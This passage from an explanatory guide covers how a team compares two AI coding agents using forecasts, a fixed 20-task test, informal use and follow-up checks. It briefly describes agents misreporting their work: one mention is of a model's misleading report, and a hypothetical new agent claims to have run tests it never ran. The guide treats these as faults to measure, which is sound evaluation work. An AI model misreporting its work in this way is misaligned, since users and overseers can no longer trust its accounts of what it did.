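The last result can also become an anchor, so everyone writes a new forecast before the retest, and the graders don't see the old scores. The team repeats the original 20 tasks to measure progress and draws some new ones in case its work has changed.

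### What informal use can add

Experienced programmers often object that they learn more from using a tool freely for a few days than from any fixed test. This is a fair objection, because a test made from past work leaves out jobs that nobody used to attempt because they took too long. Pass marks also don't show behaviour that matters a lot to users, such as the kind of misleading report that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Epoch AI. METR similarly notes that benchmarks are easy to repeat but may cover a narrow range of tasks.

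However, lucky streaks, demonstrations and visible failures have the most influence during free use. An expert can discover in an afternoon that an agent can do something new, but needs many attempts to learn how often it succeeds. Free use therefore works best when combined with repeated trials that measure the success rate.

Once the billing team has written down its forecasts, everyone may use the new agent freely. They keep a short log of surprises, good and bad. When someone logs a job as newly possible with the new agent, they give the same job to the old one. The old agent will sometimes succeed too, which nobody had noticed because nobody had tried that job on it for months.

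Suppose the sceptic notices that the new agent twice reported running tests that it hadn't run. The graders couldn't have caught this in the original 20 tasks because they saw only the code. The team writes five new tasks in which some of the tests can't run, and checks whether each agent reports this. The team keeps these results separate from the original 20 because it chose the new tasks after seeing a fault in the new agent, so including them in the total would unfairly lower that agent's score.

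Sometimes the expert and the test will disagree. If both agents pass 19 of the 20 tasks and an expert insists that the new one is much better, the test is probably too easy to show the difference, and the team needs harder tasks. If both pass about half, a better agent had plenty of room to score higher, so the team should ask the expert for the examples behind the opinion and run both agents on them several times each.
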